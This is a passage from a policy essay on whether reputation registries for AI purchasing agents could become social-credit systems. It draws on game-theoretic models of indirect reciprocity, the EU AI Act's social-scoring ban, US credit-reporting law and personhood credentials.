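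The case also shows a limit on this power, since the authorities punished the culprits within days of opening the investigation. An official of the National Health Commission also said publicly that the codes should be used only to prevent and control the epidemic (Zhang, 2022, *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only*). But the investigators belonged to the same city's Party and government apparatus, and nothing in the case suggests that they would have acted against an order from the national leadership. The sanctions may not have solved the problem even locally, since depositors' codes turned red again the next month, though the reason was unknown when Yicai Global reported it.

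The abuse was also unusually easy to detect. The depositors knew that they had come from low-risk areas, saw the colour change on their phones, and could find hundreds of others with the same bank and the same problem. If an agent's rating falls from 74 to 68, its owner has much less evidence of abuse. The owner may not know which records changed, or whether ratings also fell for the agents of other people who criticised the controller.

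The Zhengzhou case is evidence that people who control an identity-linked record with automatic consequences can use it in ways its rules forbid. It is not evidence of how officials use social credit records in particular.

### What happens without a shared rating

The theory of indirect reciprocity helps explain why central raters remain attractive despite these dangers. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight norms that sustain cooperation if everyone agrees about everyone else's reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* points out that assuming such agreement amounts to assuming a central authority that watches everyone and assigns the reputations.

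Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, removed that authority. In their main simulations, 50 players each keep a private list of who is good and who is bad. Players who aren't involved in an interaction have a 90% chance of seeing it, and anyone who sees it has a 5% chance of misreading it, independently of the others. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. For each of the eight norms, players who follow it compete with players who always help and players who never do, and everyone tends to copy whoever does best.

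Four of the norms almost disappeared, with players using them less than 1% of the time. A fifth survived, but its followers came to regard everyone as bad and never helped. Only three norms produced any cooperation. Players used the most successful, consistent standing, 89% of the time, yet the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%.

Cooperation suffers because disagreements spread. Suppose Ana misreads Ben's help as a refusal and later refuses to help him. Carla thinks Ben is good, so she marks Ana as bad for refusing him. Dan made the same mistake as Ana and thinks she did the right thing. Carla and Dan disagree about Ana, so they will also disagree about the next player who helps or refuses her. Under stern judging, which marks players as bad for helping a bad player, opinions end up no better than coin tosses. A defector then has as good a reputation as anyone else and gives up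 nothing to help others.

An honest central rater solves this problem even if it makes mistakes. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) models a single rater that uses stern judging, errs with probability u and announces its verdicts to everyone. In a population of discriminators, who help only those with a good reputation, a discriminator has a good reputation with probability 1 − u. A defector gets a good reputation if the rater wrongly approves the defector's refusal to help a good player, or correctly approves the defector's refusal to help someone the rater had earlier marked as bad by mistake. The combined probability is 2u(1 − u).

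A discriminator therefore earns (b − c)(1 − u) per round, and a rare defector earns 2u(1 − u)b. Cooperation is stable if the first amount is larger, which means that

b/c > 1/(1 − 2u).

If the rater errs 5% of the time, the benefit needs to exceed the cost by only about 11%. Even the supplier in the earlier example, whose honesty costs 1 and is worth 1.25 to the customer, would have reason to stay honest if the rater erred less than 10% of the time.

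### Why a captured rater could keep its users

People who use a central rating must also have a reason to trust it over their own judgment. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, studied this with an institution of one or more observers that publicly declares a player good if enough of the observers agree. They set the error rate for observers and players at 2% and tested four norms, including image scoring.

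For each norm, they found an institution that supported high rates of cooperation. The best one always had more than one observer, though two were usually enough. Under stern judging and simple standing, the best institution required its observers to agree before calling someone good, while image scoring needed a more tolerant one. In many cases, a single player who began to follow the institution did well enough that others copied them, until everyone followed it.

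Once everyone follows the institution's ratings, players who go back to their own judgment do worse. They will sometimes refuse to cooperate with someone the institution rates as good, and others will then refuse to cooperate with them. This makes a useful institution stable, but it could also protect a bad one. The observers in the model make only honest mistakes, so it doesn't test what happens when they lie, but the penalty for dissent would probably work the same way. Under stern judging, a buyer who knows that an agent's bad rating is false, and deals with it anyway, gets a bad rating too. Each buyer may therefore do best to follow a rating even when most buyers distrust it.

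The models differ in how they treat a rater's own interests. Hilbe and colleagues' model has no central rater, so nobody can bribe one. Radzvilavicius and colleagues say that their analysis neglects corruption, and add only a rough estimate of how much income an observer must risk losing to make bribes unattractive. Kessinger and Plotkin model bribery in detail.

Kessinger and Plotkin fund the rater through a compulsory contribution, which they call a tax. Without the rater, stern judging would leave everyone defecting and earning nothing, so self-interested players would accept any tax up to the whole gain from cooperation. With a benefit (b) of 5, a cost (c) of 1 and an error rate of 5%, this gain is 3.8 per round. A rater without competitors could therefore keep nearly all the benefit of the cooperation it makes possible. Kessinger and Plotkin calculate this maximum tax, but the raters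 in their model don't set the tax to enrich themselves.

The rater in the model also gives a bad reputation to anyone it catches evading the tax. This stops players from using a valuable service without paying for it. But a player who has always cooperated can also lose its good reputation by disobeying the rater, much like the perfect performer with 60 points.

### The price of a good name

A rater who accepts a bribe risks losing their salary. If the salary is s and audits catch a bribed rater with probability β, the bribe is worth taking only if it exceeds βs. For a rater who earns $100,000 and has a 2% chance of getting caught, that threshold is $2,000.

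Whether cooperation survives depends on how attractive it is to defect and buy a good reputation every round. Suppose there are 1,000 players, one rater who errs 5% of the time, and a tax equal to a tenth of the maximum. If audits catch a bribed rater less than about 0.15% of the time, players who defect and bribe can spread no matter how large the benefit of cooperation is. If audits catch 2%, cooperation is stable as long as the benefit is at least 1.57 times the cost. A higher tax helps because a better-paid rater has more to lose and demands a larger bribe.

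This helps against one kind of corruption, in which a rater sells individual verdicts. It relies on honest auditors and on criteria that nobody can change. A controller that gives 40 points for using its own payment service would pass every audit in the model, because no rater has taken a bribe and every score follows the rules. According to the official account, the Zhengzhou officials also abused their authority over the records for a purpose of their own, without selling red codes.

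### Several raters instead of one

The usual reply to the fear of capture is that if one rater favours its own products, buyers can switch to another, or developers can build a system that no single company runs.

Kessinger and Plotkin's model partly supports this reply. It divides the population into groups whose members agree with one another, for example because they gossip. These groups already cooperate to some extent without a central rater, so they will pay less for one. Similarly, an agent with other ways to reach its customers can refuse terms that it would otherwise have to accept.

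However, the lower income makes a rater cheaper to bribe. In the example with 1,000 players, cutting the tax from a tenth of the maximum to a hundredth means audits must catch bribed raters about four times as often. Division has its own drawback, because the more groups there are, the more often players meet someone whose group judges reputations differently. With very many groups, the model becomes equivalent to private judgment.

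Competition between raters works best if buyers can choose among them without being penalized for the choice. A buyer can then follow an obscure rater and lose nothing if that rater is accurate. But under Rönn's scheme, anyone who deals with a low scorer loses points. A buyer that trusted a second rater would lose points for dealing with any supplier the main rater scored low, so the second rater would find it hard to attract users however accurate it was.

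Having many raters may also give less variety than it seems to if they share a source of data. Suppose five companies rate purchasing agents, each with its own formula, but all buy their data on disputes from the same payment processor. Because it controls those records, the processor could raise its own agent's rating at all five companies by deleting complaints about it, even though it doesn't rate agents itself.

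A dominant platform can also make other raters irrelevant. Suppose 80% of orders go through one marketplace, which admits only agents that score 70 or more on its own scale. An agent that refuses the marketplace's terms can compete for only the remaining 20%, even if every other rater scores it highly. If it needs more orders than that to cover its costs, its owner has to accept the terms or shut it down. Other raters would help only if they could persuade the marketplace's buyers to leave.

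### Who votes in a decentralised system?

Some designers of decentralised systems let the participants decide on the rules. One way to count their votes is in proportion to the tokens they hold, which are digital assets that anyone can buy. Suppose ten accounts hold 30% of the tokens and 990 accounts share the rest. If only 40% of the tokens are used in a vote, including all those of the ten large holders, the ten have three quarters of the votes and could set the criteria without breaking any rule.

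One vote per account or wallet would be worse, because one person could create many of them to get more votes (a Sybil attack). One vote per verified person avoids both problems, but the body that verifies people and issues their identities would have a say over who votes.

Even without a central rater, one rater with enough influence can shut an agent out of a market. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (Mun, Le and Baek, 2024) models players who repeatedly adjust their opinions towards those of others until they all agree. The model requires each player's opinion to carry the same total weight, so the shared reputation is the plain average of the original opinions. Suppose nine of ten raters give an agent 100 points and the tenth gives it 0. With equal influence, the agent ends up with 90. If the tenth rater has half of all the influence, the agent gets 50, and with a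 pass mark of 70 it can't trade, even though the other nine raters still gave it 100.

Mun and colleagues also found that only four of Ohtsuki and Iwasa's eight norms kept cooperation stable against errors under this averaging. All four let a good party help a bad one and keep its good reputation. They include simple standing but not stern judging. If this carries over to AI agents, a system with no central rater would do better without Rönn's penalty for dealing with outcasts. Mun and colleagues assume that everyone starts with the same norm, but slightly different norms can gradually appear even when the original is robust to errors.

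Some newer models do without a shared reputation. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) studies players who judge others for themselves, using more than one observation. Under a rule the researchers call "look twice, forgive once", an observer looks at two of a player's actions and overlooks one bad one, so a single misreading does much less damage than in the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues. According to Lab Manager, the rule sustains cooperation without gossip or public institutions, even if people judge by different norms. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* likewise finds that private scores can stabilise cooperation despite noise if players base them on many observations.

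These results weaken the case for a central rater, and they apply fairly well to AI agents, because software can check a hundred past transactions as easily as two. However, *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) finds that cooperation needs some agreement between people's opinions, and that agreement becomes harder to reach as groups grow. Its theory allows cooperation without such agreement if something else helps, such as a division into groups. Advice from trusted contacts may help too. A University of Zurich summary of simulations by Cavaliere and colleagues reports that relying on private information limited cooperation, while following one's own past experience or friends' recommendations produced stable and prosperous populations. AgentValve's chains of trust use a similar idea for payments.

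Agents that judge for themselves still need records to judge from. A public blockchain improves those records because no single company can quietly delete an old rating, and anyone who distrusts a published score can calculate another from the same data. Decentralisation therefore weakens premise 4 most where the controller's power comes from altering records. It does much less about ratings that were false when submitted or bad transactions that nobody reported. It also doesn't help an agent with a spotless public record if the marketplace with 80% of the orders still requires 70 points on its own scale.

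## Limits that could keep agent reputation from becoming social credit

If nothing restricts how a marketplace uses scores, one with 80% of the orders can shut out an agent that has done nothing wrong. The fifth premise of the cautionary argument is that restrictions wouldn't help, because they either fail or remove the benefit that made people want the system. Six limits could test this premise: ratings that count in only one context, expiry of old records, notice and appeal, no automatic penalties by third parties, separation of an agent's record from its principal's identity, and basic services open to all.

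### Ratings that count in one context

*Social Credit System in China* (Kuo, 2024) quotes a slogan of the Chinese policy, "dishonest in one area, facing restrictions everywhere". Under a context limit, by contrast, a shopping dispute counts only when the agent is shopping. This limit alone would have protected Marta, the woman with three agents. A registry could apply it by keeping separate records for each context, or by using credentials for particular kinds of work.

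Context limits can make cooperation harder to sustain. In the donation game, cooperation is stable only if q > c/b, where q is the probability of knowing a partner's reputation, c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the partner. The ratio of benefit to cost must therefore exceed 1/q. Suppose a shared registry lets agents know their partner's reputation in 60% of encounters, and a context limit cuts this to 30%. The required ratio rises from about 1.7 to about 3.3, so a supplier whose honesty costs 1 and is worth 2.5 to the customer loses its reason to be honest.

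A deposit can make up the difference. Cheating now saves this supplier 1 and costs it 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 in lost future business. If it also forfeits a deposit of slightly more than 0.25, honesty is again the better choice. But somebody has to establish that the supplier cheated before it loses the deposit.

The simple model probably exaggerates the loss for specialists. An agent that buys only machine parts meets nearly all its partners in one context, so the limit hardly changes its q. The loss is greatest for agents that work in many fields, and for cheats who are about to move to a new one. The model also assumes that a record from one field is just as informative in another, and it omits contracts, repeat dealings, the choice of partners and checks on the work. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a client needs little trust to delegate a task whose result is easy to verify, such as a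 mathematical proof.

Deciding which records should follow an agent from one field to another is difficult, because fraud in one field matters to clients in others. A registry could share records of proven theft across all fields and keep records of late deliveries within the field where they occurred, but its operator would then come under pressure to classify more things as theft.

### What the EU's ban on social scoring covers

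The European Union has written a context limit into law, at least for people. Article 5(1)(c) of its AI Act bans certain kinds of social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or traits and treating them worse because of the rating. Kuo notes that the original 2021 proposal covered only public authorities, and that the Council and the Parliament extended it to private actors. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025.

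The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain the ban's conditions, all of which must hold at once. The guidelines are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

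| Element of the ban | How the guidelines read it | Marta's combined rating of 91% |
|---|---|---|
| Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | Covers makers and users, public or private | Doubtful, since the rating is simple arithmetic |
| The system evaluates or classifies people or groups | The score can be a number, a ranking or a label | Probably, once her name links the three agents |
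| It does so over a certain period of time | A single rating from one specific context is not enough | Yes, the records cover a year |
| It relies on social behaviour or on personal characteristics | Behaviour includes business conduct, such as paying debts | Unclear, since her agents did the acting |
| The score leads to worse treatment | Extra inspections are enough, and another organisation may have made the score | Yes, delayed benefits and lost applications |
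| The treatment is in an unrelated context, or is unjustified or disproportionate | Either is enough | Probably both |

One of the Commission's examples is close to Meritown. A municipality uses AI to score how trustworthy its residents are, and withdraws benefits from low scorers. It marks residents down for volunteering too little, returning library books late and leaving rubbish out on the wrong day. The ban would cover this, but it might not cover a city that adds up the same points by hand, because the AI Act applies only to AI systems. The Act defines these by their ability to infer how to produce an output, which excludes software that only follows rules people wrote.

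This matters for agent registries because many could be very simple. The Commission treats customers' ratings of a driver or a host as a mere sum of human scores, which need not involve AI. That changes if an AI system combines the ratings with other information to evaluate the person. The operator of Marta's registry could therefore argue that a percentage of dispute-free dealings is outside the ban. An employer that used an AI system to sort applicants partly by that percentage would have a weaker case.

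The other gap is that the ban protects natural persons, and the guidelines don't discuss ratings of AI agents. Under the guidelines, a company's score is in principle outside the ban if it isn't based on the behaviour or characteristics of individuals, even if individuals suffer indirectly. But the ban may apply if the score combines evaluations of people, such as all the employees, and directly affects them.

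By the same reasoning, the ban probably doesn't cover a shop that refuses a badly rated agent, even though the agent's owner has to shop elsewhere. If an employer uses the rating to judge the owner's job application, the rating has become a classification of her, and the ban probably applies. The furniture dealer's case would be harder. A bank that refuses her company a loan over unpaid company taxes is rating a company, but when a company has one owner and no staff, nearly everything it does is also her own behaviour.

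Article 5(1)(c) thus reduces the risk that ratings of agents become ratings of people. It does little to stop the controller from excluding a rival's agents with a pass mark of 70, which is more a matter for competition law.

### Is anyone enforcing it?

Breaking the Act's bans can bring a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide turnover. People can complain to the authorities or go straight to court. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports both options for a newer ban in the same Act. When the authorities check a company or agency, it has to show that its scoring is legitimate, which helps people who can't see how a score works.

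So far the ban has had little visible effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found no announced enforcement of the social scoring ban. It dates the rules on enforcing the bans to August 2025, but a European Commission review report says they apply from 2 August 2026. Many countries were slow to prepare. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for only eight of the 27 member states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

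Enforcement of other parts of the Act has since begun. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, to providers of general-purpose models. National authorities are responsible for most other AI systems, so a complaint about an agent registry would usually go to them. Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other sectors. A registry operator cannot infer from these actions how a court would treat a rating of an agent.

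Data protection law covers part of the gap, and it applies whether or not an AI system is involved. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data protection authority applied such rules to the tax administration's register of fraud signals and found the register unlawful because it had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose. A registry that sold records of shopping disputes to employers would have to explain how the two purposes are compatible.

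### How long should a bad record last?

Letting records expire reduces the danger that one mistake excludes someone for good, or that officials find a new use for old data. The best-known model is the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which requires credit bureaus to leave most negative entries out of their reports after seven years, and bankruptcies after ten. Criminal convictions have no time limit, and the limits do not apply to reports for loans of $150,000 or more, or for jobs that pay at least $75,000 a year.

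The law limits what bureaus report but not what they store. China's credit repair similarly hides old records without destroying them. This may be the only practical kind of expiry for agent registries, because a public blockchain keeps every old rating and anyone can copy it. A rule against using a rating after a certain date can still bind shops and scoring services, though a foreign service or a secretive landlord could ignore it.

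How much expiry weakens deterrence depends on how much an agent can gain by cheating. The agent in the earlier example handles $10,000 a month, earns $500 in fees and could steal half the money, which would bring in $4,500 more than an honest month. Suppose it can't change its name and nobody hires it while the theft is on its record. If the record disappears after 90 days, the agent loses only $1,500 in fees, so stealing is profitable. A one-year record would cost it $6,000, which is enough to deter it. Keeping the record for seven years would add a lot of punishment but little deterrence, at least against a theft of this size.

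Besides deterring misconduct, a record can help predict future conduct. In 2004, the economist David Musto studied what happens when American credit bureaus remove a bankruptcy after ten years. People's credit scores jumped, and banks gave them more cards with higher limits. Later they fell behind on payments more often than their full history would have predicted. Expiry gave people a fresh start, but lenders paid for part of it and probably passed some of the cost on to other borrowers.

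The American law could apply to some agent ratings. It covers reports on things such as a person's character or general reputation when someone uses them to make decisions about credit, insurance or employment. If the registry sold Marta's rating to employers, it might well count as a credit bureau under the law. Employers would then need her written permission to get the report, and would have to give her a copy before rejecting her because of it. The law probably wouldn't cover a rating that shops use only to deal with an unnamed agent.

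### Telling people, and letting them object

Notice and appeal reduce the harm from false records, including ones a controller invented. The depositors in Zhengzhou could complain because they saw their codes turn red, whereas Li Xiaolin lost a year because he didn't know he was on the blacklist.

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender or employer who turns someone down because of a report must tell them so and name the bureau. The person can then get a copy and dispute an entry for free. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate and must delete anything it finds wrong or can't verify. If the person asks, it must also notify employers who received the report in the past two years, and others who received it in the past six months, of the deletion.

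That last rule would only partly help with the benefits office's mark on Marta's file. The registry could tell the benefits office about the five deleted disputes, but the housing office got its copy from the benefits office, so it isn't on the registry's list of report recipients.

Errors are common enough to make such rights important. In a study published in 2013, the US Federal Trade Commission helped 1,001 people check their credit reports from the three large bureaus. About 26% found at least one error that might affect their credit score. After they complained, a bureau changed at least one report for 21% of all participants, and 5% moved into a better risk category, which can mean a cheaper loan. This is evidence that the complaint procedure corrected many of the errors.

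In 2015 the Commission followed up with 121 participants who had disputed entries but had not got all the changes they wanted. Nearly 70% still believed that at least one entry was wrong. The study could not establish whether every entry was true, so some of these participants may have been mistaken.

Legal rights also depend on access to a court. The credit bureau TransUnion flagged people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers by comparing only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged in 2011, when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 flagged people, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could claim damages for the false flag in federal court. A false record is therefore hard to challenge there before it has been sent to a business, although that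 is the best time to correct it.

In the EU, a person may have a right to an explanation as well as a correction. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Court of Justice held in a case about the Austrian branch of Dun & Bradstreet that people can demand meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind an automated decision. In a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party draws strongly on it. A registry could not avoid this duty because the shop or the landlord made the final choice. But these rights belong to people, so a company whose agent has a bad rating would have to rely on some other law or on an appeal procedure in the registry's own rules.

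The main cost of appeals is labour. If owners contested 1% of 100 million ratings a year, and each dispute took a reviewer 15 minutes, a registry would need about 150 full-time reviewers. Agents could add many more disputes by automatically contesting every bad rating, true or false. A small fee, returned to anyone who wins, would discourage that without making appeals unaffordable. Independent review would cost even more, but it is hard to do without. China's 2026 plan for company ratings lets the department that issued a grade hear the appeal, which gives a company little protection if the department lowered its grade on purpose.

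### Leaving the refusal to each buyer

A ban on automatic penalties by third parties would let a registry publish ratings but not require anyone to act on them or take points from anyone who trades with a low scorer. A buyer who thinks a rating is false could then ignore it, which would weaken joint punishment and the power of whoever sets the pass mark.

The drawback is that some buyers will also ignore true ratings. If only half of the buyers who know of an agent's bad reputation refuse to deal with the agent, a q of 0.6 has the effect of 0.3, as under the context limit.

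In ordinary trade, the loss from this limit is probably smaller, because buyers have good reason to avoid a known cheat even without a rule, since they are likely to be the next victims. The loss is greater when the harm falls on others. In Rönn's example, a maker of lithography machines loses nothing directly if a chip company supplies a reckless AI developer, so without a penalty it has little reason to stop selling to that company. If the danger is serious, a government can ban such sales, and the affected companies can contest the ban in court, unlike a fall in their score.

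Legislators could forbid registries from requiring businesses to refuse service, and competition authorities could act against a dominant marketplace that imposes such a requirement. Refusals that businesses choose for themselves, like those that merchants on Mastercard's list face, are much harder to stop.

### Proving that a person exists without naming her

A registry that doesn't record whom an agent acts for can't pool the records of all that person's agents or pass them to her employer. Keeping the agent's identity separate from the person's therefore protects people more reliably than a promise not to link them. But it also lets a cheat return under a new name, which is why many designers want each agent tied to a verified principal.

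Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way to get most of the benefit of both. A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, and an issuer gives each person at most one. It works in three steps:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that Marta is a person and doesn't already have its credential. Her phone then stores a secret that the issuer has certified.
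2. When she sends an agent to a marketplace, her phone combines the secret with the marketplace's name to make a pseudonym. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a valid credential and reveals nothing else.
3. The marketplace keeps its ratings under that pseudonym. If she replaces the agent, the new one has the same pseudonym there. At any other marketplace she has a different one, and the two can't match them, even with the issuer's help.

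A person with a thousand agents would therefore have one reputation at each marketplace, which prevents Sybil attacks, and a cheat couldn't start again there. The design also enforces a context limit mathematically, so nobody has to trust the registry to keep records apart. But it lowers q in the same way, because one marketplace can't warn another.

The credential hides only the link it controls, so a delivery address, a bank card or a name on a job application can still identify Marta. If agents reflect their owners' habits, as one study found, her agents' style may identify her too. The issuer also knows who applied and can turn people down, which is one of a controller's powers. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers partly for this reason, though a person could then have one credential from each.

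People can also sell or rent out their credentials. If the going price were $50, a fraudster could buy 100 fresh identities for $5,000 and profit by stealing more than that with them. Someone who loses money to a pseudonym also doesn't know whom to sue, so for large sums a buyer would still want a deposit or a named principal. The credential also makes it more important that bad records expire, since an honest person with one bad year can't get a new name either.

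The largest deployment of something similar is World ID, which launched in 2023, a year before the proposal. A metal sphere photographs a person's eyes to check that they haven't already registered, and an app then produces zero-knowledge proofs. By 2025 the project had verified more than ten million people and opened in the United States. But enrolling people has proved difficult. Spain's data protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting data in March 2024, and Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete Kenyans' biometric data in May 2025.

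EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. People can use the wallet to prove a fact such as their age without giving their name, but it doesn't by itself give each person exactly one pseudonym per marketplace. Commercial services for agents may be moving toward identifying the people behind them. Experian's service, for example, lets merchants trace a transaction back to a verified consumer.

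### Services that nobody can lose

Even a fair rating can do too much damage if everything depends on it. Guaranteeing basic services reduces the danger of exclusion, both for people with bad ratings and for those with none. It would also weaken whoever controls the ratings, because a low score is less of a threat to someone who can still pay bills and claim benefits.

EU banking law is a precedent. Since 2016, it has given every consumer who lives legally in the Union a right to a basic payment account, whatever their credit history. Banks can refuse on a few grounds, such as money laundering, and national regulators enforce the rule. China's 2026 plan similarly forbids officials from cutting public services that a badly rated company is legally entitled to.

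For AI agents, a basic service might be placing a prepaid order or holding a payment account. A benefits office could be required to accept claims by phone or on paper, which would also help Marta if she closed all three agents. The provider has to bear some fraud and staff costs, but it can reduce them without refusing anyone. An agent with a bad record could pay in advance, or agree that the seller is paid only after delivery.

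The European Commission applies a similar test to rewards. Its guidelines allow a shopping platform to give quicker returns to customers who rarely send things back, partly because everyone else keeps the standard procedure. The Commission also warns that preferential treatment can fall under the social scoring ban, since it leaves others worse off. Fuzhou's express line is borderline under this test, since low scorers could still use the office but had to wait longer.

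A right of this kind can't cover everything people need. It makes sense to require a bank to open an account, but not to require a landlord to accept every tenant or an employer to hire every applicant. In those cases, the law can at most forbid some reasons for refusing and require disclosure of others.

### Can the controller remove the limits?

Premise 5 is too strong as a general claim. If honesty costs a supplier 1 and is worth 5 to the customer, it can survive without a deposit even when a context limit halves q from 0.6 to 0.3. The premise is closer to the truth when honesty is worth only 1.25 to the customer. At a q of 0.3, lost business then costs a cheat 0.375, so a deposit has to supply more than 0.625, which is most of the incentive that reputation was supposed to provide. Reputation alone was already insufficient in such trades, since the supplier needed a deposit of more than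 0.25 even at a q of 0.6, and the limits widen that gap.

Some of these limits would last longer than others. A registry's promise to keep shopping and job records apart offers little protection if the operator can rewrite its terms next year. Unlinkable pseudonyms are more durable, because an operator that changes its policy still has no names to attach to its old records. It could demand names from new customers, but they would notice. Mathematics can't guarantee appeals or basic services, which need a court or regulator that the controller doesn't appoint. When the controller is the government, an agent's owner has nowhere else to complain.
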